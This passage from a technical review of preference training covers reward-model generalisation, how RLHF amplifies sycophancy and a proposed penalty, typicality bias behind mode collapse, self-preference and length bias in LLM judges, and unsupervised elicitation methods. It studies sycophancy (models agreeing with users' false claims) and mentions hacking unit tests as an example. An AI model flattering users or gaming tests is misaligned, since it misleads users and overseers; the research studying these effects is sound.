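where each *h* is the vector that represents a prompt together with an answer, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align. An answer whose representation resembles the chosen one's gains reward, whatever words it uses. For an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the answers share. Where the tokens differ but would each fit in the other's place, the effect can reverse, because tokens at the same position compete for probability. Making "Yes" likelier takes probability away from "Sure". Wordings such as "USA" and "U.S. of A."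 compete in the same way, except that here the competition interferes with learning.

Razin and colleagues prove that when answers are one token long and representations are still fixed, an implicit reward model's accuracy on tokens missing from its training pairs stays at chance, 50%, however long it trains. An explicit reward model can get them right if the representations are well organised.

The experiments trained the whole network. In one, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the researchers labelled four agreeing answers as preferred and four disagreeing answers as rejected. They then tested the models on reworded versions of all eight. On average across four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, explicit reward models ranked every reworded pair correctly, while implicit ones ranked about 2% correctly, much worse than guessing. The implicit models had learned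 to favour certain agreeing phrases, and in the process had come to prefer the disagreeing answers when the wording changed.

On ordinary preference data the difference is smaller, and it doesn't always go the same way. These are averages over six instruction-tuned models:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
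| General chat | The same test pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit reward models lead explicit ones by ten points when they move from chat to mathematics and code, which counts against dismissing them. Razin and colleagues don't explain this lead. Their account predicts only that explicit models should have no particular advantage there.

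This applies less to an untuned base model than the paper's title suggests. Before preference training begins, π and π_start are the same model, so the implicit reward of every answer is zero and there is nothing to criticise. One variant drops the starting model and scores answers by log-probability alone, which is closer to what Li's team measured. The gap remained with this variant, but those models had already been trained on preference labels. The theory describes how a lesson from a few labelled pairs spreads to other wordings, whereas a base model has already seen an enormous number of wordings in pretraining.

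The competition between wordings does carry over, so there is still reason to distrust comparisons of differently worded answers. This doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong. The chance-level result on RM-Bench's hard pairs is more direct evidence against treating probabilities as a measure of quality, although it comes from a tuned model. Verdicts may be more reliable. Razin and colleagues trained models to answer whether a response was good and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, and those models passed the rewording test perfectly.

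### When preference training amplifies a tendency

Suppose the starting model already has some leaning, wherever it came from. The formula for the odds between two answers showed that equal rewards leave the leaning alone. For a whole class of answers, such as all those that agree with the user, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the corresponding condition. Let *g* be any measurable trait of an answer. In the notation used so far, where a small β means strong optimisation, ideal preference training changes the trait's average by

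$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

The covariance is positive when, among the answers the starting model would produce, those with the trait tend to have a higher exponentiated reward. Training then amplifies the trait. The same holds if *g* measures length or the number of confident phrases instead of agreement.

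For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that have it. Let *m₁* be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers and *m₀* the average over the rest. Then

$$p_{\text{new}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

If the model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time and *m₁* is twice *m₀*, training raises the rate to 46%. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the same ratio raises the rate to about 2%. Shapira and colleagues infer that training hardly changes a model that is confident in its own knowledge. This holds when the ratio is moderate, but a ratio of 100 would raise the rate from 1% to about 50%.

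When optimisation is weak, the raters' average preference determines the direction of training, so agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Strong optimisation can reverse the direction, because the exponential gives rare, very high scores enormous weight. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 5% score 10. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. With weak optimisation (β = 10), *m₁* is 1.11 and *m₀* is 1.09, so agreement grows slightly. With strong optimisation (β = 1), *m₁* is 2.7 and *m₀* is about 1,100, so agreement almost disappears.

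### How raters produce the gap

A gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers must come from the labels on *mixed pairs*, where a rater compares one of each. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap has the same sign as the raters' average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer in these pairs, if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly and there is unlimited data. If the model fits imperfectly, the result still holds when the raters' bias is large compared with the error.

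Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. If 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. But its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so correction has a slightly higher average reward.

Raters may prefer agreement because they find it more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake and choose the answer they believe. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. They didn't test this, but the result would be useful to any company that collects ratings from its own users.

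They did measure how often real reward models have the gap. Their prompts included factual questions with a user's opinion attached, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and others where the user challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three open reward models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score.

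These reward models favoured correction on most prompts. But that majority doesn't decide the overall effect, because each prompt's weight depends on the size of its gap and how undecided the starting model was. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that style may account for some of the gap, since different instructions produced the two sets of answers and the agreeing ones may sound warmer or more assured. A few questions are also strange tests of sycophancy, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

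The measured gap predicted behaviour. In *best-of-N* selection, a model writes *N* answers and a reward model is used to select the highest-scoring one, so a larger *N* means stronger optimisation. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, the selected answers became more sycophantic as *N* grew, and on the other prompts they became less so. In a separate comparison of only one pair of checkpoints, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. All the models that wrote answers were instruction-tuned, so the experiments show how optimisation changes a sycophantic tendency, but not whether the tendency came from pretraining.

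### The proposed remedy

Shapira and colleagues suggest keeping as much of ordinary preference training as possible while forbidding it to increase agreement with false claims. Among all models that agree with such claims no more often than the starting model, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced. There is exactly one, and developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

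$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example where training raised agreement from 30% to 46%, a penalty of β log 2 brings it back to 30%. The penalty doesn't change how the reward ranks agreeing answers against each other, or correcting answers against each other. Where the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero, so training can still reduce agreement.

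The constraint uses the starting model as its standard. If pretraining or supervised fine-tuning left a model that agrees with false claims 40% of the time, the constraint keeps preference training from raising that rate but does not require it to fall.

The penalty is also hard to apply in practice. Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take too many resources, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty that limits average agreement across prompts. They haven't trained a model with it, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The method needs a detector that can distinguish agreement from politeness, and training will tend to exploit the detector's errors. Because the penalty applies only where the user is wrong, developers also need to know which user beliefs are false.

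## Fluency, familiarity and length: model likelihood compared with ratings

The covariance formula for preference training applies to any measurable trait of an answer, including its probability under the base model. If raters reward probable text, preference training pushes a model further towards it. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters do reward it, and that this is a major cause of *mode collapse*, in which a post-trained model gives almost the same answer every time. In their opening example, a model asked five times for a coffee joke replies each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged.

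### Raters' taste for typical text

Psychologists have found that people come to like things they have met before, and that they tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected a *typicality bias* in preference labels: of two equally correct answers, raters would favour the more usual one. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

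Here *r*_true is how useful the answer really is, ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt, and α is the weight raters give to typicality. The measure of typicality is the base model's log-probability.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. Then they fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a margin of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time. When they used all 28,283 pairs and added the difference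 in correctness as a second predictor, the estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

They also tested five smaller base models on four other preference datasets, and the preferred answer was the likelier one in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, and correct answers may be likelier than wrong ones. The labels in one of the four, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4.

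### The sharpening exponent

Suppose the base model is also the starting model for preference training. Putting the reward above into the exact solution gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

The noise ε(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears into the normalising constant. The exponential of (α/β) log π_base is just π_base raised to the power α/β. Collecting the powers leaves

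$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, the last factor is constant, and training raises the base probabilities to the power γ. If α/β is 2, then γ is 3, and base odds of 2:1 become 8:1. If raters had no typicality bias, the odds would stay at 2:1. Five equally good jokes with base probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10% would end up at about 78%, 10%, 10%, 1% and 1%. Because the bias works as a tiebreaker, it matters most for requests such as jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good.

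The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The derivation uses an answer's total log-probability, but the regression used the average per token. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for answers of *T* tokens is only 1 + α/(βT). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, using totals gives an exponent of 6.7, which turns odds of 2:1 into about 104:1. Using averages gives an exponent of 1.06 for answers of 100 tokens, which turns the same odds into only 2.08:1. The HelpSteer estimate therefore can't be used directly in the formula to predict how severe the collapse will be.

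### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no training. If a collapsed model always gives the most typical reply to a prompt, one can choose a prompt whose most typical reply is varied. Their method, *verbalized sampling*, asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. Direct requests to name a US state produced California 95% of the time. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for all 50 states, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often the states appear in RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus.

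The gains in creative writing were large, though a plain request for a list already achieved much of the improvement:

| | Direct request | Request for a list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity score (%) | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, diversity score (%) | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, diversity score (%) | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating of variety (1–4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
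| Stories, human rating of variety (1–4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating of variety (1–4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The pattern was similar on 40 questions that each have at least 20 right answers. Direct requests produced 10% of the right answers over 100 attempts, lists produced 64%, and lists with probabilities produced 67%. Precision fell from 100% to 96% with either kind of list. In creative writing, the basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, and more so in smaller models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality, so any bias toward typical text in that model would have affected the results.

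### How much of the narrowing comes from labels?

One of Zhang and colleagues' own experiments suggests that preference labels account for only part of the loss of diversity. They measured the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after each training stage. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct requests, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss came before the model had trained on any preference labels. Typicality bias could still have contributed to that first drop through the post-trained models that wrote many of Tülu's example answers.

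*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) reports something similar in two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, which is built on Mistral 7B. Each checkpoint wrote short stories, and the other family's base model was used to measure how surprising they were per token. After SFT, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising than its base version's, and Zephyr's were 24.9% less. After DPO, the reductions from the base version were 7.0% and 24.0%. By this measure, the writing became more typical during SFT, and training on preference labels didn't make it any more so. This fits poorly with the view that the sharpening happens in preference training. However, when each family's own final model scored the stories, the DPO stories were less surprising than the SFT stories.

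SFT doesn't have to narrow a model either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures how often two independent answers from a model match, relative to how often two answers from the target population match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than the population's. On three large public surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models tested started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on real survey answers, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than the human solutions. But Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that more data would not remove typicality bias in preference labels, because a reward model that fits its raters perfectly will reproduce their bias.

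### Likelihood and quality

The HelpSteer regression suggests that human raters tend to prefer text to which the base model already assigns high probability, so their labels reinforce a tendency the model had before. It doesn't show that the base model rates such text as better, because Zhang and colleagues used the base models to measure how typical each answer was and never had them choose the better one.

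The raters may also have had good reasons to prefer the more typical answers. Two answers can have the same correctness rating while one is clearer or more complete, and clear writing may be easier to predict. Length is another possible explanation. Long answers tend to have a higher average log-probability per token, and raters tend to like them, so a regression that doesn't control for length would attribute some of the preference for long answers to typicality. Zhang and colleagues don't mention such a control when they describe their regression.

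Quality rises with likelihood only up to a point. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers rated responses with a wide range of log-probabilities under a language model of the time. The ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, which the paper calls the "likelihood trap". A single positive weight such as α can describe the rise but not the fall.

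The association can even turn negative, depending on where the answers come from. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, sampled sets of texts from a preference-trained model and found that sets with a higher average reward had a lower average log-probability under the same model before preference training. This can happen because, in the exact solution for preference training, an answer's new log-probability is its old one plus its reward divided by β, apart from a constant. Among answers that are equally likely under the trained model, those with higher rewards must therefore have been less likely before training. This result is compatible with raters liking typical text.

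### Models acting as judges

When the rater is a language model that also favours familiar text, its labels have the same bias as human labels, or a stronger one.

An early sign came from *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), which compared GPT-4's ratings of summaries of 100 news articles with existing expert ratings and measured perplexity with an older OpenAI model. Summaries that experts gave 2 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 6.8, and those they gave 5 had 6.4. When GPT-4 gave the same scores, the averages were 8.2 and 5.3, a much wider gap. GPT-4's ratings also fell as the perplexity of the *article* rose, although an article's wording is no measure of how well it was summarised. The experts' ratings showed no such pattern. Part of the wider gap may come from GPT-4 using the scale differently, since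 on at least one criterion it gave low scores far more often than the experts did.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that familiarity also explains *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. They used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The researchers then compared verdicts with perplexity in six open models from 2023. Low perplexity swayed four of the six more than it swayed people. When perplexity was similar, most of the six also treated their own answers and other models' answers alike, which suggests that the judges were responding to familiar text rather than to authorship itself.

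The explanation had gaps. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, their most striking case, so they never tested the explanation on it. One of the four models that strongly favored low perplexity, a chat model built on Pythia, underrated its own answers.

Newer work has weakened the explanation further. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether an answer met specific requirements, some of which a program could check. On coding problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, against about 2% for code from unrelated models. Among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, nine open judges were still 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass their own failures as another model's on coding problems. The ratio was 1.03 on medical chats and 0.94 on simple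 formatting instructions, so little self-preference remained in those two. Recognition made more difference than familiarity. On coding problems, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own answers that it failed to identify.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges changed their scores for identical text when its stated author changed, which perplexity can't explain. Once the researchers controlled for quality and for how strict each judge was, self-preference without author labels was no longer statistically significant. Across languages, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports only a modest correlation (−0.3 to −0.4) between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity, and the judge still tended to prefer English answers when that difference was the same.

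The most recent comparison with human labels is *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In nine of the twelve cases where a judge rated answers from its own model family, it favoured them by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points compared with people and unrelated judges. Family membership alone doesn't predict the result, since GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but marked down those of the older GPT-4 by 7. The effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness, the most subjective criteria. Mikhailov and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, so these figures neither support nor contradict the familiarity account.

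### The same question for base models

All of these judges had been post-trained, so none of the results shows what a model prefers before post-training. One reason to expect a difference is that *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies a judge's post-training data as a factor in how strongly it favours its own answers.

Nik Khah and Bahreini ran the missing comparison. They had every checkpoint of OLMo-2 and Zephyr choose the better story in each of 200 pairs written by the other model family, with each pair shown in both orders. They first checked that each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. OLMo-2's base version chose the real story as better every time, and Mistral's did so 97% of the time.

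The base version of OLMo-2 slightly favored the more predictable story, by about 2 percentage points for a typical pair. Mistral slightly favored the less predictable one, but that difference could be due to chance. Further training did not clearly change the preference in either family. For the pairs with the largest gaps in predictability, the data rule out that further training increased the preference for predictable stories by more than about 5 percentage points.

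Even OLMo-2's 2 points are hard to interpret. Each pair contained stories from two training stages, and stories from the later stage are more predictable, so a judge that preferred them for some other reason would also appear to prefer predictable stories. The base model's preference shrank further when the researchers adjusted for stage using only the longer stories. They tried to avoid the problem by taking both stories from a single model, but the methods that made stories less predictable also made some of them incoherent.

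When one word in the question was changed to ask which text was "more creative", both base models still picked the real story, but every post-trained checkpoint failed to. Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Post-training therefore changed what the question measured, so it is risky to compare answers across training stages without a check like this.

### Length

Human raters slightly prefer longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest effect in human preference data. Model judges usually have a stronger preference for longer answers. Ten of the twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer more often than people did, and the average was 64.9%. On overall quality, judges and people barely differed when the two answers were within 25%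 of each other in length, but when one was at least twice as long, judges favoured it by 9.1 points more than people did.

Longer answers may contain more, so preferring them isn't necessarily a bias. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 generally chose longer answers, but could not determine whether those answers were better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated padding from content by adding filler to some answers and cutting others short. Two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured longer answers regardless of content, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised filler and still rewarded completeness. So even among post-trained models, a preference for length itself isn't universal.

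Training on human labels passes on the preference for longer answers. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO on human labels made answers 96 tokens longer than the starting model's at 0.5 billion parameters and 68 tokens longer at 8 billion. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) describes answers growing longer during DPO without getting better.

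The base model's probabilities do not support the idea that it already preferred long answers. Total log-probability favors short answers, sometimes even empty ones. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) searched for the base model LLaMA-7B's most probable answer to each of 1,000 prompts. That answer was empty for 70.7% of the prompts, compared with 16% and 7.7% for two versions of the model fine-tuned on complete answers.

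Yoshida and colleagues show that even a perfect model of its training text could rank a bad output first. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ equally good ways to write a paper's abstract, and one training example in a trillion were instead one of ten bad outputs, each bad output would be far likelier than any single good abstract. Yet a person sampling from the model would almost never see a bad output. An empty answer can therefore rank first even if the model has no general tendency to produce empty answers.

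Ranking by average loss per token reverses the advantage, favoring longer texts. The first few tokens of a text are the hardest to predict, and a short text has few later tokens to bring its average down. When Nik Khah and Bahreini scored texts without the prompt, a story consisting only of the word "Silence" averaged 6.2 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token. That was about three times the average for the base models' stories with the prompt included.

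Verdicts don't depend on the choice between total and average, and the same researchers estimated the effect of length on them with predictability held constant. Their slopes imply these changes, in percentage points, in the chance that a judge picks a story twice as long as its rival:

| | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, asked which is better | −5 | −11 |
| Zephyr, asked which is better | +5 | +12 |
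| OLMo-2, asked which is more creative | 0 | +7 |
| Zephyr, asked which is more creative | +8 | +14 |

The evidence that base models favor long answers before any preference labels therefore comes only from Mistral 7B judging short stories. The other base model favored shorter stories or showed no preference, depending on the question. When asked which story was better, Mistral leaned toward longer stories and the other model toward shorter ones. Post-training roughly doubled each leaning, so it didn't make both families favor length. The stories are also an awkward test of length, because the researchers cut them off at 220 tokens and some of the longest end mid-sentence.

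*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a better design to test reward models. It pairs incorrect answers to school mathematics problems with concise and verbose versions of correct answers, so that length varies while correctness stays fixed. Collecting a base model's verdicts on the same pairs would show whether it prefers the longer answer when the extra words add nothing.

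## Asking base models to judge: verdicts drawn out without labels

Asking a base model directly is an unreliable way to find out whether it prefers padded answers to concise ones, because base models often answer such questions no better than chance. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from 2024, was right only 50% of the time about which of two assistant replies was more helpful and harmless. A method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) raised that to 68% without using any human labels. ICM is a form of *elicitation*, which means getting a model to express a judgment it can already make, without teaching it a new one.

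### Labels that predict one another

ICM turns every judgment into a true-or-false claim. For two responses from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, the claim is that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. The prompt ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model's next token gives the label.

Since nobody gives the method any correct labels, it searches for a set in which each label is easy to guess from the others. To test one label, it puts all the other labelled claims in the prompt and reads off the probability of that label. *Mutual predictability* is the sum of the logarithms:

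$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here *D* is the whole labelled set, *x_i* is a claim and *y_i* is its label.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposite claims about which behavior is more harmless. One pair compares lying with honesty, and the other compares hacking unit tests (making a program pass its checks without doing its job) with writing correct code. If the claims that honesty and correct code are more harmless are labeled true and the other two false, a single idea of harmlessness explains all four labels, so each is easy to guess from the rest. No familiar idea explains the labels if honesty is labeled more harmless than lying but hacking unit tests is labeled more harmless than writing correct code.

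Labelling claims 1 and 3 true would also be coherent. Someone who had the meaning of "harmless" backwards would label them that way. The model learned the word's ordinary meaning in pretraining, and that meaning favours the usual labelling.

There is also a degenerate solution, which is to label everything true. Each label is then very easy to guess, but claims 1 and 2 contradict each other. ICM therefore subtracts a count of contradictions, *I(D)*:

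$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The weight α starts at 50. With some invented probabilities, the scores for the four claims would be:

| Labels of claims 1–4 | Probability of each label given the rest | 50 × sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
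| All true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

(The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.) In this example the degenerate solution wins, because the penalty is tiny next to the weight on predictability. Wen and colleagues did find that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs contradictions directly:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
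2. Pick another claim, or return to an old one, and give it the label the model finds likelier given all the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises by Δ. If the score falls, keep the change anyway with probability exp(Δ/T), where *T* starts at 10 and slowly decreases, so that the search can escape from a bad start.
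5. Repeat from step 2, then use the finished labels as examples in a prompt or as training data for the same base model.

The repairs matter most on Alpaca, where, without the consistency rule, the search almost always ended in the degenerate solution. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on another dataset dropped only moderately, because later steps could correct them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) notes that conditioning each label on all the others takes a lot of computation, which limits ICM to tasks with a few possible answers, such as true or false.

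### How good the labels are

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on labels from different sources and compared their accuracy on new examples. Besides Alpaca, they used solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA):

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model asked plainly | 48 | 60 | 50 |
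| Trained on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Trained on the benchmark's correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Trained on human preference labels | – | – | 65.5 |
| Trained on ICM's labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |

The Alpaca result is the most relevant to preference training, because ICM's labels did slightly better than human labels there. But each human label came from one annotator, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four people. The test set also had only 933 pairs, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points. A safer conclusion is that ICM's labels were about as useful as those from a single human annotator.

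The TruthfulQA result is less impressive than it looks because the consistency rule for this dataset used the correct labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explain in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026). The rule required two answers to the same question to get the same label if both were in fact true or both false. If the model correctly labeled one of four wrong answers, the rule also gave it the correct labels for the other three.

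Benchmark answers in the pretraining text may also have helped the base models. Wen and colleagues argue against this, partly because the models scored near chance when asked plainly. That argument is weak given their main claim that a model can contain judgments it doesn't give when asked, since those could include memorised answers. Their larger experiment avoids the problem by using private data.

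For that experiment, the researchers used the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, to label 5,000 pairs of outputs. The examples were too long to fit in one prompt, so they repeatedly fine-tuned the model on some of the labels and had it relabel the rest. They trained one reward model on the final labels and another on Anthropic's human labels, then used each to train an assistant by reinforcement learning.

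A third reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, gave both assistants about the same average score. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the human labels being better on these more clear-cut tasks. The comparison depends on one company's idea of a good reply, as represented by its reward model. It also doesn't show what the model would have learned from ordinary human writing alone, because the pretraining text may have included assistant replies.

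Of the two reward models, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was slightly better on average on a standard test. On two of the hardest parts, it reached 66% while most of the other models stayed near chance. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM had a slight advantage over the same number of human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, also describes a Haiku assistant that did better without human labels than with them. Human labels were therefore relatively more useful with the stronger model. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to outperform human labels once models have broad superhuman abilities, but the results from these two models don't show a trend in that direction.

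### Why plain questions fail

A model can score 50% and still rank every pair of answers correctly. Suppose it gives "True" a probability of 0.8 after the claim that A is better than B, and 0.7 after the claim that B is better than A. Because it tends to say "True" in general, it answers "True" both times and is right half the time. But if A is the better answer, the model has still ranked the pair correctly, since it gave the correct claim the higher probability.

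Shrivastava and colleagues found evidence that a base model's probabilities already contain information about which answers are correct. They took the model's answers to plain questions, made them consistent by marking only the more probable of two contradictory claims as true, and fine-tuned the model on the result. This almost matched training on the correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but it was not enough on TruthfulQA.

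Examples in the prompt help even when their labels are random. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought Llama 3.1 70B to within a point of the accuracy it reached with correctly labelled examples. A random label doesn't indicate which replies are better, but the example shows the model what kind of text it is continuing. On its own, "I think this Claim is" could come from many kinds of document, and a base model has no instruction to treat it as a request for a careful judgment.

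Across the three main datasets, examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the accuracy gap between asking the question alone and using a prompt full of correctly labeled examples. But when the task was to guess whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, random labels made the model less accurate than asking the question alone did.

Part of the problem was that the original prompts mistakenly ended with a space. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so after a trailing space the model mostly predicts a number. Removing the space improved results a little for plain questions and more for prompts with randomly labelled examples.

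These results make ICM's elaborate search look less important. Shrivastava and colleagues closed 83–100% of the gap with a method that needs much less compute. It feeds the model's predictions back into the prompt as examples and removes contradictions after each round. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished, and someone without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop.

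Elicitation also has a limit. When the training set grew from 2,000 to roughly 30,000 examples, training on correct labels raised accuracy by about ten more points, while the unsupervised methods that use less compute improved less, not at all, or collapsed. At the larger size, the correct labels were probably teaching the model something new.

### Whatever is most prominent

Wen and colleagues designed one test for ICM to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and decided that the sun poem was always the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better, so no method could have guessed their rule without labels, and ICM did no better than chance. ICM can only find concepts that are already salient to the model given the task description. If a developer's idea of quality differs from the model's, the labels ICM produces will reflect the model's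 idea.

But a salient concept may also be the wrong one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, made this objection to an earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe sees each question twice, once with "Yes" attached (*x⁺*) and once with "No" (*x⁻*), and training minimises

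$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

where *p* is the probability the probe gives to the text being true. The left-hand term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation, and the other rules out answering 0.5 to everything.

If *h* is any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether the text contains the word "banana", a probe that sets *p(x⁺)* to *h* and *p(x⁻)* to 1 − *h* makes both terms of the loss zero. The loss therefore can't distinguish truth from such a feature, and which one the probe learns depends on what stands out in the model's activity.

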